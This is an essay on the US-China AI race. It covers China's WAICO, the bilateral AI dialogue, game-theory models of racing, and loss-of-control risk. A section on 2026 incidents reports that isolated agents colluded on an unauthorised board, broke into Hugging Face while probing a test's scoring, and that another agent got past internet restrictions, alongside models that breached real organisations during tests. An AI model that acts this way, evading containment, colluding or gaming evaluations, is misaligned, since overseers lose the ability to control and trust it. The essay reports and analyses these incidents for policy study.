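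Beijing offers other countries cooperation on AI. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) and the organisers released the Global AI Governance Action Plan, according to Fudan University. The plan calls on governments to build digital infrastructure, support open-source development, share data and help poorer countries acquire AI. On safety, it recommends testing, sorting systems by level of risk and sharing information about threats, and it backs the United Nations as the main forum. It does not propose a limit on AI capabilities or penalties for countries that ignore the plan.

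WAICO has moved quickly for an international organisation. Twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Brazil, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Eight more, including Viet Nam and Iran, signed on 30 and 31 July, according to *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026), a Chinese foreign ministry statement reposted by EIN Presswire. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). Xinhua also reported that the foreign ministry said on 9 November that China was the first country to ratify and that the organisation had 38 founding members. A Russian government decree accepting the agreement took effect on 26 November, according to the Russian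 business site Klerk.ru.

WAICO's members come mainly from Asia, Africa and Latin America, and none of the 37 states that had signed its agreement by the end of July belongs to the G7. The agreement put the headquarters in Shanghai but did not settle who would run the organisation. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), written from the standpoint of European standards bodies, described the leadership and governance as still unsettled in August.

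Foreign minister Wang Yi told the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, that WAICO is meant to spread the benefits of AI, help the Global South avoid a new "AI divide", and support the UN's leading role, according to EIN Presswire's *Wang Yi Meets with U.N. Secretary-General António Guterres* (2026), another reposted ministry text. Tsinghua CISS's *From Shanghai to the World* (2026) notes that China has also offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses. Yet WAICO is an independent body outside the UN system, and Caixin Global (2026) links it to Beijing's ambition to lead on AI standards and infrastructure. Guterres still welcomed it. At the conference he said that technology shaping humanity's future "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

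WAICO offers help, the benefit-sharing half of Aschenbrenner's bargain, and its stated purposes don't require anyone to give up anything in return. That makes it easier to join, but it also leaves WAICO, as it stands, unable to enforce a nonproliferation regime. A Chinese leadership that wanted to secure the world would have to add inspections and penalties later, and members would probably see those as the domination that Beijing accuses Washington of seeking.

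### The dialogue with Washington

The Chinese government's attitude to loss of control seems to have changed since 2024. At talks on the dangers of AI in Switzerland that year, the Chinese delegation dismissed runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls, according to four participants cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, then the American national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. The two governments did agree in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

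Anthropic's Mythos alarmed Washington and Beijing in 2026 because it could break into computer systems. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. The Chinese commerce ministry announced that the first session took place in September as part of the regular trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Bessent chaired it, according to the Taiwanese outlet United Daily News.

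When the presidents met in Washington later that month, the Chinese foreign ministry said they had agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents and on a "China-US AI Dialogue" about risks and benefits. The White House described much the same outcome but used Trump's term "super intelligence" and said both leaders had agreed to adopt it, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The Chinese ministry continued to use "AI". Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called the dialogue an "important pathway" for global governance, said it should be based on respect, fairness and reciprocity, and again asked for the UN to have a central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

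A more detailed account of Chinese aims came from 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), in *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary account associated with China's state broadcaster, which cited a person involved in the negotiations. It listed three topics for November:

- common standards for grading AI risks, including a definition of serious loss of control;
- rules for notifying each other when a model goes out of control or escapes, with deadlines and consequences for failing to report;
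- wider participation, so that China takes full part in discussions of AI and more countries are heard.

A government that saw runaway AI only as an American pretext would have little reason to want deadlines for reporting an escaped model. But all three topics would suit a country that is behind. Beijing would learn about accidents in American laboratories through notification, and wider participation would dilute American influence.

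In November, the US and Chinese presidents discussed AI safety while their governments continued to dispute chips. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries objected. Three days later, in Shenzhen, Xi told Trump that their countries should guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent then said the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. No written statement after the talks contained that agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

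The two governments had set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, United Daily News reported. In a Caixin column three days before that round, Gilad Abiri argued that the talks should move on to what developers must do before they release a system. Public accounts of the dialogue record no commitment by either government to slow its development of AI. Kyle Chan, who had testified to Congress on China's priorities, thought an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Beijing has so far sought recognition as one of two powers that manage AI together, which is a different ambition from securing the world alone.

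### Whether China is racing at all

A Chinese victory is most likely if China is trying for one, and specialists disagree about whether it is. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) concludes that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". Rendall and colleagues see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they note that China does not, at least in public, talk or act as if it were trying to beat the United States. They cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the politics of AI and traces the story of a Chinese race for lasting dominance almost entirely to American sources. Some who tell this story probably believe it, but much of the lobbying comes from technology companies that would profit from looser regulation. Rendall and colleagues compare these companies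 with past interest groups that exaggerated foreign threats.

Chinese chip purchases fit their reading. Bessent said that Chinese firms had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip they could buy under licence, because China was building up its own chip industry. A government that expected the contest to end in two or three years would presumably buy every good chip on offer and worry about self-reliance later, but one that expected it to last decades might well put its own industry first, as Beijing is doing. The small number of orders suggests that China is in less of a hurry than American hawks fear, though not that it has given up on winning.

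Leading Chinese companies say they want superintelligence. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has named AGI as the company's goal, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI only a step toward superintelligence. William Hannas, Huey-Meei Chang and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argued in January 2025 that China has a state-driven plan to reach general AI by several technical routes at once. If they are right, anyone who watches only for giant language models will miss part of the effort. The Special Competitive Studies Project's list of Beijing institutes that openly pursue AGI supports their argument.

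China also has a motive to compete. Chris McGuire, a former official on the US National Security Council, thinks the United States is ahead but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese armed forces want AI that makes decisions faster than an enemy can. That is evidence of military competition, but an army can automate its targeting even if no one in the government believes in superintelligence.

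Much of this dispute is over what counts as racing. Everyone involved can accept that Chinese companies pursue AGI, that the state funds some of them, and that the government's published priority is to spread AI through the economy. Evidence that the leadership had put superintelligence ahead of its other goals would help settle the dispute. Signs of this might include moving scarce chips from consumer services into one enormous training run, ordering companies to stop publishing weights, or gathering the best researchers at a closed site. China could hide some of these steps, as it hid its nuclear weapons work in the 1950s and 1960s, so the lack of public signs is weaker evidence than it would be in an open society. It is still some evidence, because a sudden end to open releases would be impossible to hide.

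Rendall and colleagues add that China may feel compelled to join a race if the story of one becomes widely accepted, whereas Aschenbrenner expects it to join whatever Americans do. The disagreement matters in practice mainly for the next few years, because American restraint might influence China if its course is still open but would give it time to catch up if it is bound to race.

### How a Chinese outcome would compare with an American one

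*Situational Awareness* bases its case for stopping China on the Chinese Communist Party's record. Aschenbrenner lists the detention of a million Uyghurs, the suppression of Hong Kong, the censorship of private messages, and threats to take Taiwan by force and "reeducate" its people. He argues that superintelligence would make this kind of rule very hard to end, and that a Chinese lead would give the Party the means to extend it. He admits that he does not know what the Party intends and that it might leave other countries alone, but he worries that nobody could stop it if it did not.

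The strongest part of this argument is that a government that controls the press, the courts and the succession has few ways to discover and correct its mistakes. This doesn't require Chinese leaders to be unusually wicked. The Party has changed course before. After Mao died in 1976, his successors ended the Cultural Revolution and, from 1978, opened the economy, which lifted hundreds of millions of people out of poverty. But the change had to wait for Mao's death, and officials he had purged carried much of it out. Xi removed the limit on presidential terms in 2018, and a ruler with superintelligence might also live much longer and might not need officials. The reforms therefore reflect well on Chinese officials but offer little reassurance about a system in which one person no longer depends on them.

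Rendall and colleagues give two reasons to think the gap between the outcomes is narrower than Aschenbrenner supposes. If nobody can control a superintelligence, it makes no difference which government built it. And an American monopoly could itself empower a dictator at home. A rough calculation, which is not theirs, shows how much this matters. Let *A* be the value of a free American outcome and *C* the value of a Chinese one. Suppose there is a chance *m* that the superintelligence escapes control whoever builds it, and a chance *d* that the American project, if it stays under control, falls to a domestic ruler as bad as *C*. The expected advantage of an American victory is then

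(1 − *m*)(1 − *d*)(*A* − *C*).

With *m* at 30 per cent and *d* at 20 per cent, the advantage is 56 per cent of what it would be if neither danger existed. It disappears only if catastrophe or dictatorship is certain. So this argument shows that people should accept less extra danger to make sure the United States wins, not that they should be indifferent between the two countries.

People outside both countries might find the gap smaller still. China has not fought a full-scale war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, while the United States has fought several, and Beijing does not make its help conditional on elections. A government in Central Asia or Africa might face less interference under a Chinese order than an American one. But American power has restrained China so far, so its conduct abroad is poor evidence of what it would do with no rival left. Taiwan's people have reason to doubt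 that noninterference would apply to them. For many others, noninterference would mean that China protected their rulers and did not care how those rulers treated them.

The remaining claim is that a competent central government would manage some of the dangers better. It could stop companies from racing each other, shut down a reckless laboratory overnight and track who was using a dangerous model. In 2026 nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise, and Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health data portal, according to VOA. A state that supervised its laboratories more closely might have prevented both. The argument is strongest for misuse and for competition between domestic companies, where the problem is a lack of central control.

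Central control works less well when the central government does not know what is happening. In January 2020 police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about a new illness, and less than three weeks later the government sealed off the city of 11 million people. The same system that was slow to admit the danger then acted very fast. In a worse case in the Soviet Union, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people, and the authorities blamed contaminated meat until after the Soviet state had fallen. If an AI system were quietly getting out of control, getting the bad news early would likewise matter more than having the power to act on it.

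China's government also has to believe in a danger before it will use its power to prevent it, and its delegates were dismissing runaway AI as recently as 2024. It doesn't yet seem to have the systems it would need, either. Paul Triolo, a consultant who specialises in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that before the new incident channel could work, both governments would need to require their major AI companies to report serious incidents. Without such rules, Beijing could learn of an accident in a Chinese laboratory too late for its authority over the company to help.

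## The case against racing: whether a national lead buys safety

The American plans, and any Chinese one, assume that the winner will still control its AI when the race is over. Critics of racing argue that the race makes this less likely. In the most thorough version of their case, they accept nearly all of the racers' premises and try to show that racing to win defeats its own purpose.

### How the reasons for racing turn into reasons against it

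*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from two assumptions without which states would have no need to race. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. The second is that governments know this and care most about their own survival. The paper adds that the advantage can be decisive only if AI improves in a sudden leap, because rivals could match gradual gains. The advantage must also overcome nuclear deterrence, because otherwise a nuclear power could still threaten to retaliate.

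If these assumptions are true, a rival with nuclear weapons has reason to attack the project before it succeeds. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid that. The rival might not understand what superintelligence means, but then it isn't racing and there is no need to beat it. The project might stay secret, which is unlikely because it needs enormous data centres. Or the rival might hold off because it thinks it can still win, which it will believe only if the race is close. This is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner, because the two-year lead he wants as a margin for safety is also the kind most likely to provoke a Chinese attack. If Chinese spies can copy the work, China has less reason to attack, but the lead shrinks.

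Even if the project avoids war, its makers could lose control of the superintelligence they build. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely this is in general, but they think the racers' own assumptions make it both more likely and more harmful. An AI that could defeat the armies of the great powers would threaten its makers' survival if it escaped their control. A leap sudden enough to outrun every rival would also leave very little time to check whether methods that controlled the last system work on the next one. If the makers did keep control, they could dominate their own country as easily as foreign ones, so the project might destroy the democracy it was supposed to protect.

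One can avoid the argument by assuming that AI will bring large military gains but never enough to disarm a nuclear power. A national project would then be less provocative, but losing the race would also be survivable, so there would be less reason to hurry. Katzke and Futerman do not object to a general American lead in technology.

The link between speed and loss of control is less certain than the rest. If alignment turns out to be easy, a sudden leap could go well. But a sudden leap would also give the people in charge the least time to find out whether alignment is easy, so they would have to bet that it is.

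### Seven ways for the project to fail

Barnett and Scher list the ways in which an American project could go wrong, in roughly the order in which they would happen:

1. The lead is too small, and China overtakes the United States.
2. Dangerous capabilities spread, for instance to terrorists who want biological weapons.
3. The prospect of an intelligence explosion leads to war, nuclear threats or mutual sabotage.
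4. Progress stalls because the project needs more compute than the country has, or because automated research brings smaller gains than expected.
5. The AI is misaligned, and people lose control of it.
6. The AI works but gives no decisive advantage, perhaps because rivals can still retaliate with nuclear weapons.
7. Government fails. Somebody seizes power with the AI, or officials are too afraid of abuse to use it, or the measures needed to secure the world are too invasive for the public to accept.

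Any of these would defeat the plan, but they are not equally bad. If progress stalls, the government has mostly wasted money. Barnett and Scher's misalignment category covers two cases. Alignment may be too hard for anyone to solve in time, or it may be easy and the project may fail anyway because it rushed. Racing causes the failure only in the second case. In the first, the only safe choice is not to build the system, and a lead helps only if the leader uses it to stop.

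Barnett and Scher also rate the American project against three alternatives, including "Light-Touch", which is roughly the present arrangement, and "Threat of Sabotage", in which states hold each other back by threatening to wreck each other's projects.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
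| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |

These ratings are Barnett and Scher's judgements, and the halt they favour comes out best. The ratings also leave out how hard each scenario would be to bring about, though they list that difficulty separately as a drawback of the halt. By their ratings, a national project would keep dangerous models away from terrorists better than private companies can, but it would raise the risk of war and lock-in and would not reduce the risk of losing control of AI.

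### Whether a state should hold back if its rival might not

Racing can be the rational choice for each country even when the race is terrible for everyone. In Katzke and Futerman's example, American officials believe that if they race, they have a 90 per cent chance of controlling a superintelligence and a 10 per cent chance of a loss of control that threatens human survival. They also believe that if they hold back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, and they consider Chinese domination as bad as losing control. They will therefore take the 10 per cent risk.

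The example depends on treating the two disasters as equally bad. Suppose that losing control is *k* times as bad as Chinese domination, and that China would also have a one in ten chance of losing control. The expected harm from racing is then 0.1*k*, and the expected harm from holding back is 0.2 × (0.1*k* + 0.9). Holding back is better if *k* is greater than 2.25. Most people would probably say that human extinction is more than 2.25 times as bad as foreign domination. When scientists discussed whether the first atomic test might burn up the atmosphere, the physicist Arthur Compton said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to run that risk.

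Katzke and Futerman argue that China faces the same dangers as the United States, so both countries would prefer that neither built superintelligence. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. In Katzke and Futerman's illustration, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state that expects its rival to hold back should do the same, because 10 is better than 2. With these numbers, holding back is the better choice if the chance that the rival will do the same is above one in nine. Inspections would not need to be perfect to give that much confidence.

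The most important number here is the 2 a state gets for winning alone. Aschenbrenner would put it far higher, since he expects the winner to protect the free world and share the benefits with everyone else. If winning alone were worth more than 10, the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the better choice whatever the rival does.

In that prisoner's dilemma, each side gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it wins and gets 4, and the other gets 0. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) lower the payoff for a mutual race to 1 because of its dangers, and the payoff for winning alone to 3 because they doubt that the winner would get a decisive advantage. They point out that a state must control its AI before it can use it to control other states, and that a rapid intelligence explosion makes controlling the AI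 harder.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but this is only just true. With the revised numbers, racing does as well as holding back if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races, so a government with any doubt about its rival would still race. They stress that only the order of their numbers matters. They also argue that cooperation would bring its own benefits and that a country that holds back makes its rival more likely to do so too, neither of which the table includes.

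American restraint does not need to have a very large effect on China to be the better choice. Suppose China would hold back 20 per cent of the time if the United States raced. With the revised numbers, restraint is better if it raises that chance above about 47 per cent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if it is certain that its rival will race regardless. The dispute is therefore partly about how China would respond, and the evidence that Beijing has not put superintelligence ahead of its other goals supports the critics more than Aschenbrenner.

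### Whether a lead can pay for safety

The risk of losing control of AI doesn't depend on which state wins the race, so a lead would have to reduce that risk to make AI safer. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain the problem with a simple model by Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes on AI risk. A developer's "safety range" extends up to the most capable AI it could build safely, and its capability frontier is the most capable AI it has built. The developer is safe while the frontier stays inside the range. It can use tests to detect when the frontier is about to leave the range, but the warning is useless if it can't stop. Much safety research consists of such tests, so a state committed to speed benefits much less from it.

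If racing makes AI develop twice as fast, researchers also have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum themselves set out a good reply for supporters of racing. Researchers learn most about aligning powerful systems by studying powerful systems, and AI may soon do much of the research. Slowing down years in advance might therefore achieve little, while a few months of research with very capable AI assistants might achieve a lot. But this is an argument for reaching a certain level of capability and then stopping, so it supports a national project only if the government would actually stop.

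*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how a lead could make AI development safer. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of precaution from 0 to 1, which is also the chance that its AI will cause no disaster if it wins. Precaution slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its precaution, and the highest score wins. A team gets 1 if it wins without a disaster, 1 − *e* if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here *e* is enmity, which ranges from 0, where a team does not care who wins, to 1, where it regards a rival's victory as no better than a disaster.

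Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is 0.2 ahead, and each team values a rival's safe win half as much as its own (*e* = 0.5). If the leader chooses precaution *s*, the follower can overtake only by cutting its own precaution to just below *s* − 0.2. Overtaking is then worth almost *s* − 0.2 to the follower, and letting the leader win is worth 0.5*s*, so the follower will overtake if *s* is above 0.4. The leader therefore can't go above 0.4 without being overtaken, and the chance of disaster is at least 60 per cent.

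In general, the leader's maximum precaution is its lead divided by the enmity, capped at 1. A lead of 0.4 would allow a precaution of 0.8 and cut the risk to 20 per cent. Halving the enmity to 0.25, with the lead still at 0.2, would have the same effect. If doubling the lead also doubled the enmity, the risk would stay at 60 per cent. On this model, Aschenbrenner is right that a lead improves safety, but the critics are right that a project which frightens its rival may lose as much safety as it gains.

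The numbers are illustrative, and the model is greatly simplified. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model assumes a disaster hurts every team equally. Each team also chooses its level of precaution only once, so a leader can't speed up and then pause. The leader in the model spends its whole lead on safety, which critics doubt a government would do.

*Racing to the Precipice* also finds that extra teams can make disaster more likely. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that dividing an industry's fixed resources among more firms pushes them toward speed. Both results favour a single national project over several competing companies.

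*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race in which competitors can adjust their speed continuously, so a leader can pause. Fudenberg and Koh study two firms but think their results might also apply to the United States and China. In the model, safety knowledge improves at a steady rate, and disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's AI advances beyond that knowledge. When the danger is great enough, the firms can restrain themselves without government intervention. The leader runs ahead to a chosen distance, then pauses until either safety knowledge or its rival catches up. So a self-interested leader may use its lead for safety.

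How great must the danger be? If the risk of disaster is a constant λ per year whenever AI is ahead of safety, two level firms do better by pacing themselves together than by racing together when

λ > (1 − *g*)(α − β).

Here *g* is the speed of safety progress as a share of the firms' top speed, and α − β is how fast each firm's profits grow when both race. If racing makes profits grow by 20 per cent a year and safety progresses at half the top speed, pacing is worthwhile for the firms only when λ is above 10 per cent a year. This threshold is appallingly high because the firms count only their own lost profits. A government that counted its citizens' lives would slow down at a lower level of risk. But it might also see much more at stake in losing than a firm does, which would make it more willing to race.

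Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain, because a cheater can build a bigger lead before anyone responds. A secret national project would create this problem. By contrast, Armstrong and colleagues find that information about other teams increases the danger. The findings probably differ because teams can respond to each other in one model but not in the other. A team that makes one irreversible choice will cut its precautions if it knows it is slightly behind, whereas teams that can keep adjusting can slow down more safely when they know a rival has slowed down.

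Other models suggest that fear of disaster alone won't stop a race that has already begun. In the game behind *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two careful developers earn 59 each, while a careless one facing a careful rival earns 121.6 if it avoids disaster. Mutual care is therefore stable only if carelessness brings disaster more than 51.5 per cent of the time. Once both are careless, neither gains by being careful alone unless the risk is above 92.1 per cent, because the careful one would earn only 5.4. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that players will race however large the catastrophe is, because it threatens them whoever wins and so its size doesn't affect their choice, while the fear of coming second does.

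If these models are right, preventing a race is much easier than stopping one. That is a reason not to start a national project while China's course is still undecided. It is also a reason for a country already in a race to want as large a lead as possible, because only the leader can slow down without losing.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that Washington would use a lead to make AI safer. They point out that Aschenbrenner assumes the American government will treat safety as an important goal, while the Trump administration has announced that it wants global dominance in AI and has shown little interest in alignment. They would rather have countries share alignment methods, which doesn't require being ahead in the race. The United States did something similar during the Cold War when it told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear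 weapons, because a Soviet accident would have been an American problem as well.

### The break-ins and pauses of 2026

In 2026 the leading American companies lost control of some of their own agents, though in a limited way. METR, which tests AI systems, investigated the July attack on Hugging Face in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026). The attackers were among about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another but had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

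Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

These incidents mostly support the critics' case. A plan to use a lead to work on safety depends on someone noticing problems in time, and the victim in the OpenAI incident went public before OpenAI had found the cause. The incidents also happened at companies that know as much as anyone about controlling AI.

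These incidents are weaker evidence of the catastrophe that critics fear. METR thought the Hugging Face attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the test's scoring program worked, which is far from a plan to take power. Aschenbrenner could also answer that private companies' poor security is why the government should take over. But stricter security would have to contain the AI as well as keep spies out, and at both companies the agents got out through tests that were supposed to be safe.

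The pauses that followed give more support to the view that developers will use a lead for safety. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused for two weeks the training that prepares its latest models for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and suspended its riskier training for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). Both companies slowed down despite fierce competition with each other, and anyone who says that competitors never use a lead for safety has to explain why.

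The explanation may be that they used very little of it. On 1 September OpenAI classed its new model, GPT-6 Astra, as its first to reach the "Critical" level of danger in hacking, and two days later it began releasing the model with limits on its hacking abilities. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past the company's internet restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI then paused all other tool-based training and use of its most capable models, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The company had resumed work after an earlier pause and needed another within a month. It paused both times only after a failure, and Aschenbrenner's plan needs leaders who will stop before one happens.

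In 2024, Dario Amodei wanted a coalition of democracies to scale up quickly and win. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, he instead asked for slower progress to give safety work "an extra year or two". He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to bringing in the evaluators without waiting for anyone else.

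Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced their support. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the American government to back an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. Critics replied that government intervention might mainly protect the leading companies. That suspicion is reasonable, since a leading company loses least when everyone slows down.

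President Trump said in late September 2026 that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", the Associated Press reported. His administration did sign a voluntary accord with six technology companies on internal controls and outside auditors. But in a national project the president would decide whether to pause, and that September the heads of the companies were readier to slow down than he was. This is that year's best evidence for the critics' claim that a racing state would not use its lead to slow down, though another president might decide differently.

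Amodei's change of emphasis helps the critics, because one of the best-known advocates of an American lead now thinks speed is the more urgent problem. But his proposal does not refute the case for a lead. If China joined in, the United States could slow down without needing one. Otherwise, to take an extra year or two without falling behind, it would need a lead at least that long.

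## Whether one state can gain a decisive lead and keep it

As far as anyone can measure it, the American lead over China has never reached the two years that Aschenbrenner wants. Epoch AI, a research organisation, compares models on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Since 2023, every model at the top of the index has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

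Under a single-state plan, the leader must therefore get much further ahead than this, or show that a lead of a few months is enough. It must then turn that lead into power over a rival that has nuclear weapons and the world's largest manufacturing industry.

### How far ahead the United States is

Estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models depend heavily on who chooses the tests. In April 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that evaluates AI models, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had seen. CAISI (2026) judged it to be about as good as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own results made it look level with American models that were only two months old.

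CAISI estimates how able each model is and how hard each task is from which models solve which tasks. On its scale, 200 extra points triple a model's odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are about twelve times as high. If DeepSeek's model had an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should solve it more than nine times in ten.

The gap was very small on well-known tests. On one set of competition mathematics problems, DeepSeek's model scored 97 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 100. But on hard hacking challenges DeepSeek's model scored 32 per cent to GPT-5.5's 71, and on a programming test that CAISI had kept private it scored 44 to GPT-5.5's 78. Developers can train for public tests, sometimes without meaning to, because the questions circulate online. CAISI committed to its list of tests before seeing any results, so its estimate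 deserves more trust than DeepSeek's, even though an American agency has reasons to want an American lead.

The UK AI Security Institute found a smaller gap in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), which compared downloadable models, all of them Chinese, with American companies' closed models. On short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched American models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the institute had measured gaps of six to ten months. It warned that the results covered only hacking and did not show whether Chinese developers would match the large jumps that Anthropic's Mythos and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

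Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July, soon provided some evidence for each side of the argument. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), a newsletter, reports that Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 tests whose results Moonshot published, and Claude Fable 5 on 12. But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by British and American government testers, placed it significantly below the newest American models at hacking. As with DeepSeek, the Chinese model came closest to its American rivals on tests its developer had chosen.

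Converting a gap in scores into months is imprecise. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best downloadable models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months, or eight points on its index. It also found that the top score has been rising by 14 points a year since late 2024. At that rate, eight points would take about seven months. The top score rises in jumps, so the same gap can look like four months or seven depending on when the last jump came.

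The United States leads China by roughly four to eight months in released models. Outsiders cannot measure unreleased models, and a national project would keep its best work secret. The US lead may therefore be larger than these figures suggest, but neither government can reliably tell what the other country's laboratories are holding back.

The American advantage in computing power is much larger than the advantage in capability. In early 2025 about three-quarters of the known capacity in large AI clusters was in the United States and about 15 per cent in China, though the known clusters were only a minority of the total. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 16 times as much computation to train GPT-5 as Moonshot used for Kimi K2 Thinking, though it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. The two models scored 150 and 145 on the index, so the much larger amount of computation produced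 only a modest lead, equal to a little over four months at the recent pace.

American companies design most of the best AI chips, but TSMC makes nearly all of them in Taiwan, which Beijing claims. Aschenbrenner left open how many chips China could make. China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States. If chips stay scarce, the United States can probably keep its advantage in computing for some years. If chips become plentiful and power runs short, as Aschenbrenner expects for the largest clusters, the advantage could pass to China.

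### What could widen the gap or close it

If Aschenbrenner is right, a seven-month lead could be long enough to be decisive. He says that in a rapid intelligence explosion, a few months could separate roughly human-level AI from AI far beyond it, and that the first such systems might be able to shut down a rival's armed forces by hacking alone.

If the United States automated AI research seven months before China did, and automation made research ten times faster, the United States would make as much progress in those seven months as it would have made in 70 at the old pace, or nearly six years. China would then automate its own research and speed up too. It would still be seven months behind, but for a while each of those months would represent ten months of progress at the old pace. China would catch up once the technology approached its limits and progress slowed, so the United States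 would have to use its lead before then.

A tenfold acceleration is a guess, but many experts consider it plausible. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts. More than half thought there was at least an even chance that technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. But five years is much longer than seven months, and if the acceleration built up gradually, China might automate its research before the American lead had grown very large.

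Rivals can also copy models without breaking in. In distillation, a developer pays to use a better model and trains its own on the answers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* covers an American accusation that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's models. Distillation might explain why Moonshot's Kimi K3 did better on familiar tests than on the hardest hacking problems, since a model trained on another's answers may not learn to solve problems the other was never asked about. If so, a leader would keep some advantage even over a rival that copied its model successfully.

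Merely showing that something works can help a competitor. Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group that studies how advanced AI might change society, cites OpenAI's o1, the model that popularised long chains of reasoning. OpenAI announced it with a graph showing that its answers improved with more computation, and he thinks the graph alone made such systems much easier to reproduce.

Publishing a model's weights lets everyone catch up at once, and built-in safeguards may do little to limit the damage. DeepSeek V4 Pro offered little resistance to hacking tasks, and UK AISI could get past it by asking again. So if Chinese companies keep publishing weights and stay four to eight months behind, the United States would have that long to act before any government with enough chips could run comparable models.

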